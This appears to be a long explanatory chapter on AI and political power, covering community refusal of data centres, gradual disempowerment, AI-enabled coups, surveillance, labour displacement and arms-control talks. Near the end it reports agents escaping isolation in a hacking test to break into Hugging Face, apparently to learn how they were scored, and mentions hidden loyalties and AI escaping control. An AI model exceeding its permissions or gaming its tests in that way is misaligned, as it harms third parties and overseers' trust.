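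Communities have also set rules for their own members. English Wikipedia lets administrators delete pages of unreviewed AI text without the usual week of discussion. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, bans AI-written contributions, while the developers of Linux's core accept AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it. A strict ban keeps out careless work but depends on contributors being honest, because reviewers can't reliably recognise good AI-written code.

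Communities find outsiders harder to control. AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, put a heavy load on small sites. Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views in 2025 but 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. Sites can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a file, but crawlers can ignore it. GNOME, a project that makes desktop software for Linux, therefore made each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before loading a page. In one test, only about 3% of some 84,000 requests got through, which suggests that nearly all of them came from machines.

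The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, a faster and more convenient feed of Wikipedia's content. The articles are free to copy, so the companies are paying for reliability, and the foundation can't charge much more than it would cost them to do the copying themselves.

### Who controls a language?

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has decades of recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it wanted software that could transcribe them, so it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud. In ten days it had 310 hours of speech matched to text, according to Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (MIT Technology Review, 2022). Te Hiku says its speech-recognition system now gets about 92% of words right.

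Te Hiku refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. It shares them under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Users must respect Māori values, use the recordings only in ways the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefits back to Māori people. Governments elsewhere have paid for national language models, but in this case the speakers' community decides who may use the data.

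Te Hiku's refusal didn't keep others from building Māori speech tools. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 1,381 hours of Māori speech, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected in the competition. Mahelona and colleagues at Te Hiku objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023) that nobody had asked Māori people, and questioned where the recordings came from. Te Hiku kept control of its own archive and of a tool that its listeners trust, but it couldn't stop others from using the plentiful spoken Māori that people had put on the internet.

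### When does refusing work?

Communities, like the Pentagon's AI suppliers, have most leverage when the other side has no good substitute.

| Who refused | What the company could use instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, over the Ashburn site | Other land, or a lawsuit against a county where it has many more projects | Amazon gave up the site |
| Aurora's residents | Other sites, or an application filed before the deadline | One developer left and another applied |
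| Stack Overflow's moderators | Few people with the same experience | The company changed its rules |
| Stack Overflow's authors | The answers already published | The company kept them |
| Te Hiku Media | Māori speech from other sources | OpenAI built its own system |

Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn, had more leverage than a town where a developer builds only once. Amazon says it has invested more than $63 billion in the county since 2011 and presumably wants to build more there, so a lawsuit over one campus could have lost it goodwill for its other projects.

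A small town rarely has this advantage. If the company in the invented dispute would lose $60 million by moving, the town could demand up to that much, but it could demand almost nothing if a neighbouring town had an equally good site and asked for nothing. If every town in the region makes the same demands, they regain that leverage, which is why ten pauses across Colorado matter more than one. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) also points out that companies find it hard to lobby hundreds of local governments with different rules, which helps local opponents.

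Developers can still leave the region. Candidates who wanted data center moratoria lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* asks whether projects will move there or abroad. But a delay costs AI companies that need power quickly more than it would cost the builder of an ordinary warehouse, so they may pay a lot to avoid a long search for a site.

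A community's bargaining power depends on timing as much as on scarcity. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a huge data centre in about four months, before most neighbours knew of the plan. Residents of the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby fought over the gas turbines that powered it, but in 2025 the county granted permits for 15 of them. By then the data centre was already running, and there was little left for residents to block. Some towns have learned from such cases to act earlier. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause when developers approached its neighbours, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

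### Do local vetoes serve the public?

Critics say that a few hundred neighbours can stop something that would benefit millions. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy coalition that Facebook helped to found, compares data centres to railways and highways and argues that halting them would harm the national interest. Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Companies are usually the small group, but here the residents are, and people in other states who would have had slightly cheaper AI have little reason to attend the hearing.

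The Ashburn case partly supports the critics. Loudoun County collected about $1.2 billion in property tax from some 233 data-centre buildings in fiscal 2026. At the average per building, the four cancelled buildings would have brought in around $20 million a year, so the $70 million package equals roughly three and a half years of lost tax. The new homes will also bring in some tax, but residents who live miles from the site may have lost money to protect the view in Ashburn.

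Vetoes also protect companies that already have data centres in the area. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that these companies may be able to charge higher rents if local limits keep out competitors.

The best defence of a veto is that it makes the developer pay for harm it would otherwise leave to others. Suppose a data centre is worth $10 million a year to its owner and customers, and does $1 million a year of harm to 200 households. It should go ahead, but without a veto the households may get nothing. With one, the company has to offer them at least $1 million a year. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that such bargains can reach the best outcome whoever holds the legal right, provided that bargaining costs little. Agreement is hard to reach when all 200 households must consent, since any one of them can hold out for more. A council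 that votes by majority avoids this problem, but it may spend the money on something that doesn't help the households that were harmed.

The economist Todd Buchholz, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, recommends that towns welcome data centres but insist that developers pay for power, water and grid upgrades. A town can enforce limits on noise and water on its own, but it has much less control over electricity prices, because a data centre it turns away may connect to the same grid from the next county. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centres after Google proposed one in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, but the pause doesn't apply in Hermantown.

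## Could states and companies come to need people less?

Residents and volunteers can bargain with a company by refusing to supply something it needs and can get only from them. Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials have bargained this way for much longer. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but little of the company would have remained if the staff had left.

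AI that could do the employees' work would have made their threat much weaker. Several writers think losing such leverage could eventually leave most people with very little power.

### How the argument runs

1. Rulers and companies need people to do the work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders.
2. People who are needed can refuse, so rulers and companies offer them something in return, such as wages, schools or votes.
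3. AI and robots become able to do most of this work more cheaply, and anyone slow to use them loses to rivals who aren't.
4. Refusal then costs rulers and companies little.
5. Most people get only what owners and rulers choose to give them.

History supports the second step, up to a point. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, including many who had fought in the war without having it. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries raised taxes on the rich most when they conscripted mass armies. But cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and conceded almost nothing, because the planters could punish refusal with violence. People have leverage only if somebody needs them and they can safely refuse. AI could undermine the first condition if it replaces people, and the second if it is used to monitor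 them.

To illustrate the fourth step with invented figures, suppose a government collects 90 of every 100 units of revenue from wages and people's spending, and 10 from company profits. A general strike that stops half of all human work for a year costs it about 45 units. If AI companies' profits later supply 80 units and people supply 20, the same strike costs it about 10.

### Three versions of the argument

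In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone planning it. They think that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. A company that requires human approval for every decision would lose to one that lets AI decide, and ministries would face similar pressure from rival countries.

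If the loss is mild, people could grow richer while a shrinking part of the economy responds to what they want. If it is severe, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, and even basic goods could become hard to afford in a booming economy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI and shared out the proceeds, the problem would only move to people's relationship with the state. People would depend on payments that the state could stop, and they would have lost their economic influence over it. They offer some ideas for slowing the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

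In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put more of the blame on the incentives of identifiable people. They compare AI to oil. A "rentier state" lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens, so it gains little by educating them. If companies and governments earned their money from AI, they would have as little reason to invest in people. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but governments would not need to fund schools to produce future taxpayers.

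Drago and Laine also suggest watching how much governments rely on taxes from companies. These taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the company share rose towards those levels, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that someone who wants to take over a country has always needed many helpers, and that AI could replace them. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to end it by a vote of 190 to 0. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag the members out and had not done so.

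Suppose each person a plotter relies on has a one in 200 chance of refusing or talking, independently of the others. If the plot needs 500 people, there is an 8% chance that nobody refuses or talks. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is 90%. One refusal doesn't always stop a government. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops into Beijing, but other units went in.

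Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. A leader might command AI workers and weapons that are loyal to him personally. Someone might train hidden loyalties into AI systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design. Their proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and dividing access to powerful systems among several bodies.

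These remedies conflict with the Pentagon's demand that suppliers allow "all lawful uses" of their AI. Building refusals into military AI would protect the public from a rogue president, but it would also give the company that trained the model some power over the army, because the model's refusals would reflect the company's judgement, whereas a soldier who refuses an order acts on his own.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse | AI-enabled coup |
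|---|---|---|---|
| What people are no longer needed for | Work, culture and government together | Work and taxes | Force and administration |
| Who gains | Perhaps no person at all, as AI systems make more of the decisions | Owners of AI, and the governments that tax them | A leader or small group |
| Does anybody intend it? | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| How much work must AI replace? | Most of it | Most of it | Only what the plotters need |

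The last row matters most for judging when each version could happen. A president could stop needing human troops while the economy still needed human bakers, nurses and builders.

### What happened in oil states?

Researchers can test the comparison with oil because governments have been living on oil income for decades. Oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, to increase some kinds of corruption and, in poorer countries, to help start armed conflicts. But researchers have disagreed about how large the political effect is, and even about whether it exists.

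Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most studies had compared oil states with other countries over fairly short periods. A country might have both oil and a dictator for reasons that long predate its first well. They used long historical records to follow each country over time, and found no evidence that reliance on oil and minerals had promoted dictatorship in the long run. Other political scientists reworked the same data and concluded that oil had little effect for most of the 20th century but has hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They attributed the change to governments taking over, in the 1970s, oil income that foreign companies had previously kept.

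If that is correct, the curse depends on who receives the money. Most of the profits from AI go to companies in a few countries, so a government elsewhere could lose the taxes its workers used to pay without gaining AI income to replace them. That government would still need its people but have less to offer them.

The institutions a country has before the money arrives also seem to matter. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its state fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

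*The Intelligence Curse* compares Norway with the Congo, but a commenter on LessWrong thought this proved little because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Drago and Laine also compare two more similar countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single ruler for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

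Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising, as Oman's did, spent oil money on the population, while rulers who did not fear one mostly kept it. People in Oman therefore had leverage that did not come from their work.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Rivals can build similar AI models, though they can't copy an oil field, and open-weight developers give their models away. An AI company that stops spending on research falls behind within months. Competition may therefore keep the profits from AI well below what an oil state earns, or pass them to the owners of chips, land and power stations. Drago and Laine still expect AI's effects to be worse than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers and clerks.

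### Does surveillance make it harder to refuse?

Drago and Laine doubt that people could copy Oman's success, because they expect AI to help governments spot a revolt before it starts. China offers the best evidence on this. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched reports of protests and other unrest with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. After unrest in an area, its police bought more of these systems, and unrest later fell in places that had bought more.

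A fall in unrest could have had other causes, such as concessions to the protesters. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but not how much the police spend. Weather that usually brings crowds out had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had more facial recognition. The study counts only unrest mentioned in news reports, so some of the apparent calm could reflect better censorship. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software for commercial customers as well, so the state's fear of protest helped China's AI industry grow.

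Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) addresses more directly whether rulers then spend less on people. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell who the opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content, while one who can identify them needs only to arrest them. He compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems, which were far simpler than today's AI. Spending on public security and arrests of political activists rose, while the provision of public goods fell. The counties still needed their workers, so the result is better evidence that rulers provide less when they have less to fear from people than that they provide less when they need people's work less.

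People can still protest under surveillance. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against strict Covid controls. The police used phone data and cameras to trace people afterwards. Within weeks the government dropped most of the controls. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the virus was spreading despite the controls, which were also damaging the economy.

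### Has AI replaced many workers yet?

Employers still need most people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first version, a year earlier, put the relative fall at 13%, so the gap seems to have grown. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the gap, because both hit young programmers at about the same time.

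An employment gap among new workers could matter more later than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will soon have it, even if AI can't yet do the job. If firms stop hiring junior accountants in 2026, they will have fewer senior ones in 2036 and more reason to use AI instead. The employment figures fit this account but can't confirm it, because no one yet knows whether young people shut out of these jobs will learn other skills.

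In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official pay records to a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or recorded hours, although many employers encouraged their use. The data end before the arrival of AI agents that can work for hours on their own.

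AI developers have moved much faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise that work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even so, an AI company's employees may have less leverage in a few years than OpenAI's employees had in 2023.

### Will AI spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect changes of this kind to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products. The last stage can be slow even when laboratory progress is fast. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

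In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that errors will slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. As AI improves, they expect more people to work at specifying and supervising what it does. Those workers would be hard to replace, so they would keep some leverage.

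Recent adoption figures can support either side. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using it after nearly five more years. That is slow compared with the pace of AI research but fast compared with the spread of electric motors. Many of the firms already using AI use it for very little.

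Slow adoption of AI is a good reply to fears about the whole economy but a weaker one to fears of a coup, because a president who wants AI for the security services does not have to wait for hospitals and businesses to reorganise. Armed forces at war also adopt technology faster than hospitals do, as Ukraine has shown with drones.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues, who describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, neglect reactions that could counter these losses, such as protests, new laws and plain dislike of the technology. He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its collapse by withdrawing their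 money. He calls a break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity", and thinks it could come before the AI does.

Opposition to data centres is one such reaction. Another, aimed more directly at AI, is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. After 148 days, the writers won a contract that stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. They struck while the studios still needed them, which is the sensible time to act for anyone who expects to be needed less. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a studio bound by this contract must still compete with film-makers who haven't signed it, and they also expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence opinion and law.

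### Ownership, votes and law

People can have power without being needed for their work. Owners are the clearest case, since shareholders get dividends whether or not they could do any job in the company. If everyone owned part of the AI economy, replacing workers would make most people richer. But ownership is now very uneven, with the richest tenth of American households holding close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

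People also keep their votes when they stop working. Pensioners in rich democracies rarely work or serve in armies, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. Their position may be stronger than that of people who have never had jobs, because pensioners once worked and younger voters expect to retire too. Still, they are the largest existing group whose income depends mainly on political support.

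Alaska is a smaller test. It has paid each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise to restore it in full. The state still pays a dividend, but in most years since then legislators have approved less than the old formula would give. So voters defended part of a payment they did nothing to earn.

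Votes and property rights work only if someone enforces them. Courts have no troops, so they rely on officials and police officers who expect to obey rulings. A government that replaced those people with machines could ignore a judge more easily. The proposal to train AI to follow the law matters because, if the police of 2045 are largely automated, court orders will be enforced only if the software follows them.

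Democracies with working courts, wide ownership and regular elections have several protections against workers losing their leverage, while dictatorships have few. Norway's experience suggests that it is better to put these protections in place before the money arrives, when owners and officials still need the public and so have more reason to agree.

### Is AI already a fourth actor?

All these arguments are about which people would gain power from AI. A separate question is whether AI systems could come to hold power themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some already do, and that laws should treat them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises.

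They count an AI system as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily avoid it, whether or not it is conscious or has rights. Courts came to treat companies as actors on the same reasoning, because other people were already negotiating with them, regulating them and adapting to them. An AI system that freezes a bank account or screens out a job applicant can meet this test. Markets don't meet it, because no identifiable body makes their decisions, so the framework excludes something that Malone counts as a supermind.

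Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, accepted authority and physical force. They think AI is strongest at controlling information and influencing how people interpret it. Its weakness is that its authority comes from the people and institutions that delegate decisions to it. Unlike a minister whose policy fails, an algorithm can't explain, apologise and try again.

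In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to set grades for school-leavers whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry ministers went back to teachers' assessments within four days. The algorithm is a poor example of an independent power because ministers could drop it so quickly and it had no goals of its own to pursue against their wishes.

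Other systems are harder to remove. A British program for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest its decisions. Officials paused parts of it but kept the approach. To claimants, the program might as well have been making its own decisions, but the department chose to keep using it. Treating the software as the decision-maker could help officials avoid blame.

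### Could groups of AI agents become rivals?

A group of AI agents might be a more plausible new contestant for power than a single program, because people also become more powerful by organising. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and reply to one another. The researchers counted a group as collectively intelligent only if it did better than its best member working alone. They added their own agents, which posted three kinds of task for the others to respond to.

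| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions; single models got 7.0% and 15.7% |
| School arithmetic with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies gave the right next number |

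The low score on the exam questions mostly reflects a lack of comments. Among the 35 questions that drew any, discussions reached the right answer on three (8.6%), while single models got 14.3% and 20.0%. The comparison is rough because there were so few questions. Over three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question. The arithmetic task suggests that the agents could combine information from others when they replied.

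Experiments with people gave groups a shared task and a reason to finish it, but no agent on MoltBook had to answer anything. People on social networks rarely stop to solve a stranger's physics problem either. The result from Li and colleagues is therefore good evidence that large numbers alone don't produce a capable group, but we can infer little from it about teams of agents whose designers give them roles and a common goal.

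In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a group of OpenAI agents with a common task broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face without permission. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

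Agents that can cooperate against their operators' wishes meet part of the definition of a rival. To remain rivals, they would also need resources that their opponents couldn't take away. Agents that run on one company's computers depend on that company completely. That would change if they could earn money and rent computers from many suppliers, or if an institution relied on them so heavily that switching them off would do more damage than leaving them on. For example, a hospital whose agents ran admissions, staff rotas and the pharmacy could not shut them down quickly, even if it found that they were assigning beds by rules no doctor had approved.

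## Can the rivals agree on limits?

Governments and companies could avoid some of these dangers by agreeing not to build or use certain systems. But rivals often fail to adopt limits that would benefit them all. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, explains why and suggests what might help.

### A race between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to limit a new weapon or race to build it. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

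| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If countries A and B both limit the weapon, they save money and feel safer, for a payoff of 3 each. If both race, they end up level but poorer, with 1 each. If only one races, it gains an advantage and gets 5, while the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. The tribes in Schmookler's parable face a similar choice.

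Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too, leaving the cheat with only 1. Cheating then brings 5 − 4q on average, which is less than the 3 from complying if q is above 50%. Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat, but they must catch a larger share when the gain from cheating is larger.

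| Payoff from racing alone | Chance of early detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 89% |

The bottom row resembles a race for superintelligence that gives the winner lasting control over everyone else. The top row resembles a race for a system that might escape its owner's control, a danger that Rendall and colleagues stress. In the top row, neither country wants to cheat, but each will still race if it expects the other to, because limiting alone brings 0. At these payoffs, each country has to be more than 50% sure that the other will keep its word before it will limit.

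Rivals who expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to keep a promise. Suppose each limits the weapon until the other races, and then races for good. If d is the chance each year that their dealings continue, limiting brings 3 / (1 − d) in total and cheating brings 5 + d / (1 − d), so limiting is better if d is above 50%. If a breach stays hidden for two years, cheating brings 5 in each of them, and limiting is better only if d is above 71%. Repeated dealings don't help if one side can win so completely that the dealings end.

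A third party with the power to punish is the simplest remedy. Racing while the rival limits brings 2 more than limiting, so an expected fine of more than 2 removes the temptation. A fine of 10 would work even if officials caught only one cheat in four. Governments could impose such fines on companies. Countries have no authority above them, which puts them in what Malone calls an ecosystem, where they have to rely on inspections and fear of each other's reactions.

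### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. This 1980 treaty has 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) describes how the treaty works. The laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because governments adopted it in 1995, before such lasers were in general use. It probably helped that few armies thought they needed the lasers.

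The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that all the others support. At the review conference of December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). By then 40 countries had called for a ban or restrictions, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few governments supported it. The conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022.

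In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the CCW had responded with "the lowest common denominator". The CCW asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement, but not to negotiate one. The experts had ten days a year and had to reach consensus.

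Some governments obstructed the CCW's other meetings, for example by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. *CCW Report* (2025), a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, suggests this was why members struggled to find anyone willing to chair the next review conference.

The experts nevertheless adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. More than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

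### What did the November conference decide?

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Russia's objections to the procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

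The talks ended after 4 am on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to draft an agreement, and they will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The mandate they got lasts two years and is weaker than the one they sought.

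Support for a treaty is weaker than the 163 votes in October suggest. A government loses little by voting for a General Assembly resolution, and some that voted for this one were evidently not among the 100 or so that wanted binding rules soon. Still, if all of those 100 belong to the CCW, they make up more than three-quarters of its members, a large enough majority to pass a measure in most parliaments.

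The simple race may not describe the countries that resisted, because it assumes that everyone prefers a shared limit to a shared race. Suppose A is better at making the weapon, and so expects to get 4 when both race. A then has no dilemma, because it doesn't want the limit. The United States, Russia and Israel all have advanced weapons industries, so this may be closer to how they see their position. The consensus rule gives such countries a veto, but it also keeps them in the talks. A treaty adopted over their objections would mostly bind countries that don't have the weapons.

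### Could a treaty go ahead without the objectors?

Governments have twice negotiated weapons bans outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When its members couldn't agree on a full ban on antipersonnel landmines, Canada invited willing countries to write one elsewhere, and they finished it in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch has suggested the same route for autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots wants negotiations with all those willing to take part.

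A treaty of this kind can influence countries that stay out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it hardly used such mines in the two decades after 1997. Campaigners had made using them embarrassing, and many of its allies had given them up.

The mine ban treaty was less effective where members felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they would leave, because Russia, which had never joined, was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. A treaty against autonomous weapons would have little effect on the fighting in Europe if countries that feel safe signed it but Russia's neighbours did not.

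### How would anyone check a weapon?

An inspector can recognise a landmine by looking at it, but an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software, which its owner can change overnight. Inspectors would need to check who chose the target, and within what limits.

Wreckage can show some of this, but it may not reveal whether someone chose the target before launch, as with Russia's V2U drones. Armies could fit weapons with sealed records of each decision and hand over the records after a suspicious attack, but a country with something to hide would have a strong incentive to claim that they had been destroyed.

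Governments would also have to agree on what they were checking for. Russia and Ukraine already define human control differently, so inspectors could examine a drone perfectly and still disagree about whether it was legal.

A ban on particular designs would be easier to monitor. For example, governments could require every weapon that can attack people to have a working communications link. That rule would leave out much of what the campaigners want, but an investigator could check compliance by opening up the weapon.

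### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have taken smaller steps. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue".

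The leaders' aims seemed to differ too. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). President Xi Jinping said AI should always be under human control.

Rivals can agree on a channel for discussing AI incidents more easily than on a limit, because neither gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. Besides the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. A similar accident in a Chinese hospital's computers could look like sabotage.

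In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

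The victim of an incident can often check afterwards whether the other side reported it. But a government may stay silent because a report would reveal what its AI can do or which of its companies was careless. A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

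Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account was vaguer and mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

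Nobody has published details of the "joint guardrails" on AI that Trump announced on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the United States and China would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that rules would slow American companies and help China. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

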